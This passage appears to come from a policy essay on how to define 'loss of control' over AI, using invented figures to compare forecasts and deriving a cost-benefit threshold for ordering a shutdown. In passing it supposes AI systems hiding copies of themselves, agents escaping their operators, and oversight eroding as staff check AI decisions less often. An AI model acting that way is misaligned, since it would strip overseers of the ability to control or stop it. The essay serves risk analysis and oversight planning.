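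Chin and colleagues describe a similar movement between levels of control, in which the loss of one part of a system becomes permanent and spreads upward. Of the three definitions, only the graded one names both the start and the end of such a process.

### What the definitions do to a forecast

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a forecast depends on the definition. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a recoverable event that costs $100 billion and a 0.01% chance of an unrecoverable event that costs $550 trillion, the figure at the top of Stix and colleagues' scale, and that at most one of them can happen in any year. The expected loss from an event is its chance multiplied by its cost.

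| | Wide | Narrow | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 2.01% | 0.01% | 2% recoverable, 0.01% unrecoverable |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 18.4% | 0.1% | 18.3% recoverable, 0.1% unrecoverable |
| Expected loss per year | $57 billion | $55 billion | $2 billion recoverable, $55 billion unrecoverable |

Two forecasters who disagree only about the meaning of "loss of control" would report probabilities that differ by a factor of 201. Their estimates of expected loss would still be almost the same, because the rare event accounts for about 96% of the expected loss.

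A single wide probability can also make the most important change hard to see. If the chance of the unrecoverable event doubled to 0.02%, the wide probability would rise only from 2.01% to 2.02%, but the expected loss would almost double, from $57 billion to $112 billion. Halving the number of recoverable events would cut the wide probability to 1.01% but reduce the expected loss by only $1 billion.

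These results don't show that governments should ignore recoverable events. The 0.01% is a guess about something that has never happened, so past records can't confirm it. If the true figure were below about 0.00036%, or one in 275,000 a year, the recoverable event would account for more of the expected loss.

Recoverable and unrecoverable events may also be connected. Suppose that every event begins as recoverable and one in 201 becomes unrecoverable. The yearly chances would be the same as before, but every unrecoverable event would have started as one that people could have stopped. An improved emergency response that halved the proportion becoming unrecoverable would then reduce expected losses by about $27.5 billion a year. A forecaster who treated the two kinds of event as unrelated would miss this benefit.

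Some surveys already specify whether the outcome they ask about allows recovery. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The word "permanent" excludes case B. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 researchers. The question set no deadline, so these answers are not directly comparable with a yearly probability.

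The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the question for their audience, whose median answer before the event was about 50%. The organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and more than two years had passed. The organisers list all three as likely reasons for the gap, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

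Experts may also disagree partly about what the term means. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the finding that some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible, while others consider it likely. Its definition uses the ambiguous phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and experts who interpret that phrase differently could give very different probabilities even if they expected the same future.

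Tkeshelashvili and colleagues avoid this problem when they argue that even a 5% probability should make loss of control a security priority, because they specify that the probability is for the worst case. A 5% chance of a deleted database would not justify the same conclusion. Forecasters need to state what period a forecast covers and whether recovery is possible, by whom and at what cost.

### Losing control gradually

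Even a carefully worded forecast can be hard to check if control is lost gradually over many years. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare such a loss to the history of the Soviet Union. Its citizens first supported the Bolsheviks' promises of peace and land, then gradually gave up control of their property and speech to the party. Eventually the leadership maintained the system mainly for its own sake, and no one fully controlled it. A historian could defend several dates for the loss of control. The example also shows that apparent permanence can be misleading, because the Soviet state lasted for decades before dissolving in 1991.

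*Signals in the Noise* describes how the same thing could happen with AI agents. As the agents prove useful, operators check their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Suppose a ministry starts by checking every decision its AI system makes, then each year checks 10% fewer than the year before. It checks fewer than half after seven years and fewer than a tenth after 22. If loss of control is defined as checking fewer than half, it begins 15 years earlier than if the threshold is a tenth, although nothing special happens in either year.

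There could still be a definite moment after which recovery is impossible. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes a point of no return from extinction, and suggests that people might pass that point while happy and unaware of it. In the ministry, it might come when the last official who could do the work without AI retires. A narrow definition therefore has a sharper boundary in theory, but people may be unable to see it. The signs that a wide definition relies on, such as less frequent checking, are visible much earlier but don't show how close the point of no return is.

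A gradual loss of control also makes a poor warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an event prompts action when, among other things, it is timely, makes a strong impression and happens suddenly. A slow decline in oversight isn't sudden, and by the time it makes a strong impression it may no longer be timely, so regular measurements are more useful than waiting for an incident. The ministry could test each year whether its staff can still run the service without AI for a week, and record how much the test costs.

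### When a shutdown is worth its cost

During a sudden event, officials may have to act before they know whether control can be regained. They may not know how many copies of a system exist, whether it has hidden some, or whether other governments will cooperate. They can still estimate the chance that the event will become unrecoverable, and compare the expected losses from acting and from waiting.

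Let *C* be the full cost of a shutdown, including the harm it does to other people. Let *p* be the chance that the event will become unrecoverable if officials don't order one, and *L* the loss in that case. If officials do nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If they order a shutdown that is certain to work, they lose *C*. The shutdown is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when:

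*p* > *C*/*L*

If the shutdown costs $50 billion and the unrecoverable loss would be $5 trillion, the shutdown is worth its cost when the chance of that loss is above 1%. Officials should therefore act even if they are 98% sure that the event would end without permanent loss.

Officials can apply this rule without deciding whether the event counts as loss of control. If they waited until it met a narrow definition, *p* would be close to 100% and a shutdown would probably be useless.

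At the threshold, 99 of every 100 shutdowns would be unnecessary. The rule includes the direct cost of these false alarms, which is *C* each time, but not their effect on later decisions. After several unnecessary shutdowns, network operators might refuse to cooperate with the next one, or voters might remove the officials who ordered them.

False alarms will be common even with a good test. Suppose that one incident in 1,000 would become unrecoverable, and that a test detects 99% of those but also flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 incidents, it flags 99 that would become unrecoverable and 999 that would not, so only about 9% of flagged incidents are dangerous. That is well above the 1% threshold, so the rule still supports a shutdown each time, although about 10 in 11 shutdowns would be unnecessary.

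A shutdown might also fail. If it works with probability *s*, it removes only that share of the expected loss, so the condition becomes *p* > *C*/(*sL*). With a 50% chance of success, the threshold in the example rises from 1% to 2%.

Recoverable harm, by contrast, lowers the threshold. Suppose an event that stays recoverable does harm *H* unless an early shutdown prevents it. The threshold then becomes (*C* − *H*)/(*L* − *H*). If *H* is $20 billion, it falls to about 0.6%. If *H* is larger than *C*, the shutdown is worthwhile even with no risk of permanent loss. Officials who looked only at unrecoverable losses would therefore sometimes act too late.

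The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but officials could instead wait a day to learn more. Waiting makes sense if the information is valuable and the system isn't spreading. If it is spreading, the shutdown may do more damage tomorrow or be less likely to work.

Gruetzemacher appears to favour a much higher threshold for the most drastic measures. He wants officials to order a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure only if the threat exceeds the near-certain catastrophic cost of the shutdown, and only after extremely confident verification. The rule also sets a high threshold when a shutdown is expensive enough. If shutting down power supplies would cost $2.5 trillion and avoid a $5 trillion loss, officials should act only if *p* exceeds 50%.

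But if the loss is $550 trillion, the threshold for the same shutdown is less than 0.5%, and insisting on confident verification could be a serious mistake. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that officials may be unlikely to get such verification quickly, so he suggests keeping these measures as a last resort. His caution is easier to justify for a severe economic disaster than for a threat to humanity's survival.

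That difference also shows the rule's greatest weakness, which is that it requires a price for everything. Deaths in hospitals without power belong in *C*, and the loss of self-government belongs in *L*, but people disagree about what price to put on either, or whether to price them at all. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, *C*/*L* is zero and the rule recommends any shutdown in response to any suspicion, which would make it impossible for governments to function. The rule is most useful for large but finite losses, and for identifying which disagreements about *p*, *C* or *L* would change a decision.

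### Choosing a definition for each task

People who decide how to prevent disasters have good reason to put unrecoverable events in their own category, because a mistake there can't be undone. They can't expect strong evidence before they act. Uuk and colleagues argue that studies of the most dangerous capabilities may never show convincingly that results would hold outside the laboratory, because responsible researchers won't create the conditions needed to find out. A regulator that demanded the same standard of evidence for every risk would tend to neglect this one. The case for giving it priority still depends on how much is at stake, since nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is.

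Response planners need a definition that includes costly but recoverable events and distinguishes degrees of loss of control, because isolating a data centre requires different equipment and authority from shutting down a country's networks. There is little evidence about where to draw the lines between degrees. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* reports that no earlier work had tested escalation criteria against real incidents to see whether they identify the events they should.

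A wide definition is best for early warning, which aims to notice patterns in events that each do little harm. This recommendation has better support than the others because aviation and banking already collect near misses, and the Loss of Control Observatory has shown that people can do something similar for AI. But it is uncertain whether such counts predict severe events. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents might be impossible to detect, trace to their cause or recover from, so monitoring is necessary but cannot be the only safeguard.

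Using "loss of control" without qualification does the most damage in public communication, because one listener may imagine a faulty chatbot and another the end of humanity. IST complained in August that analysis of the summer's incidents had been either very alarmist or too dismissive. A graded definition would help if officials also described the degree in plain words, for example by saying that an agent had escaped its operator, that engineers could still stop it, and that doing so would interrupt card payments for two days. Researchers could find out with a fairly simple experiment whether people would understand such an announcement better or trust it more.
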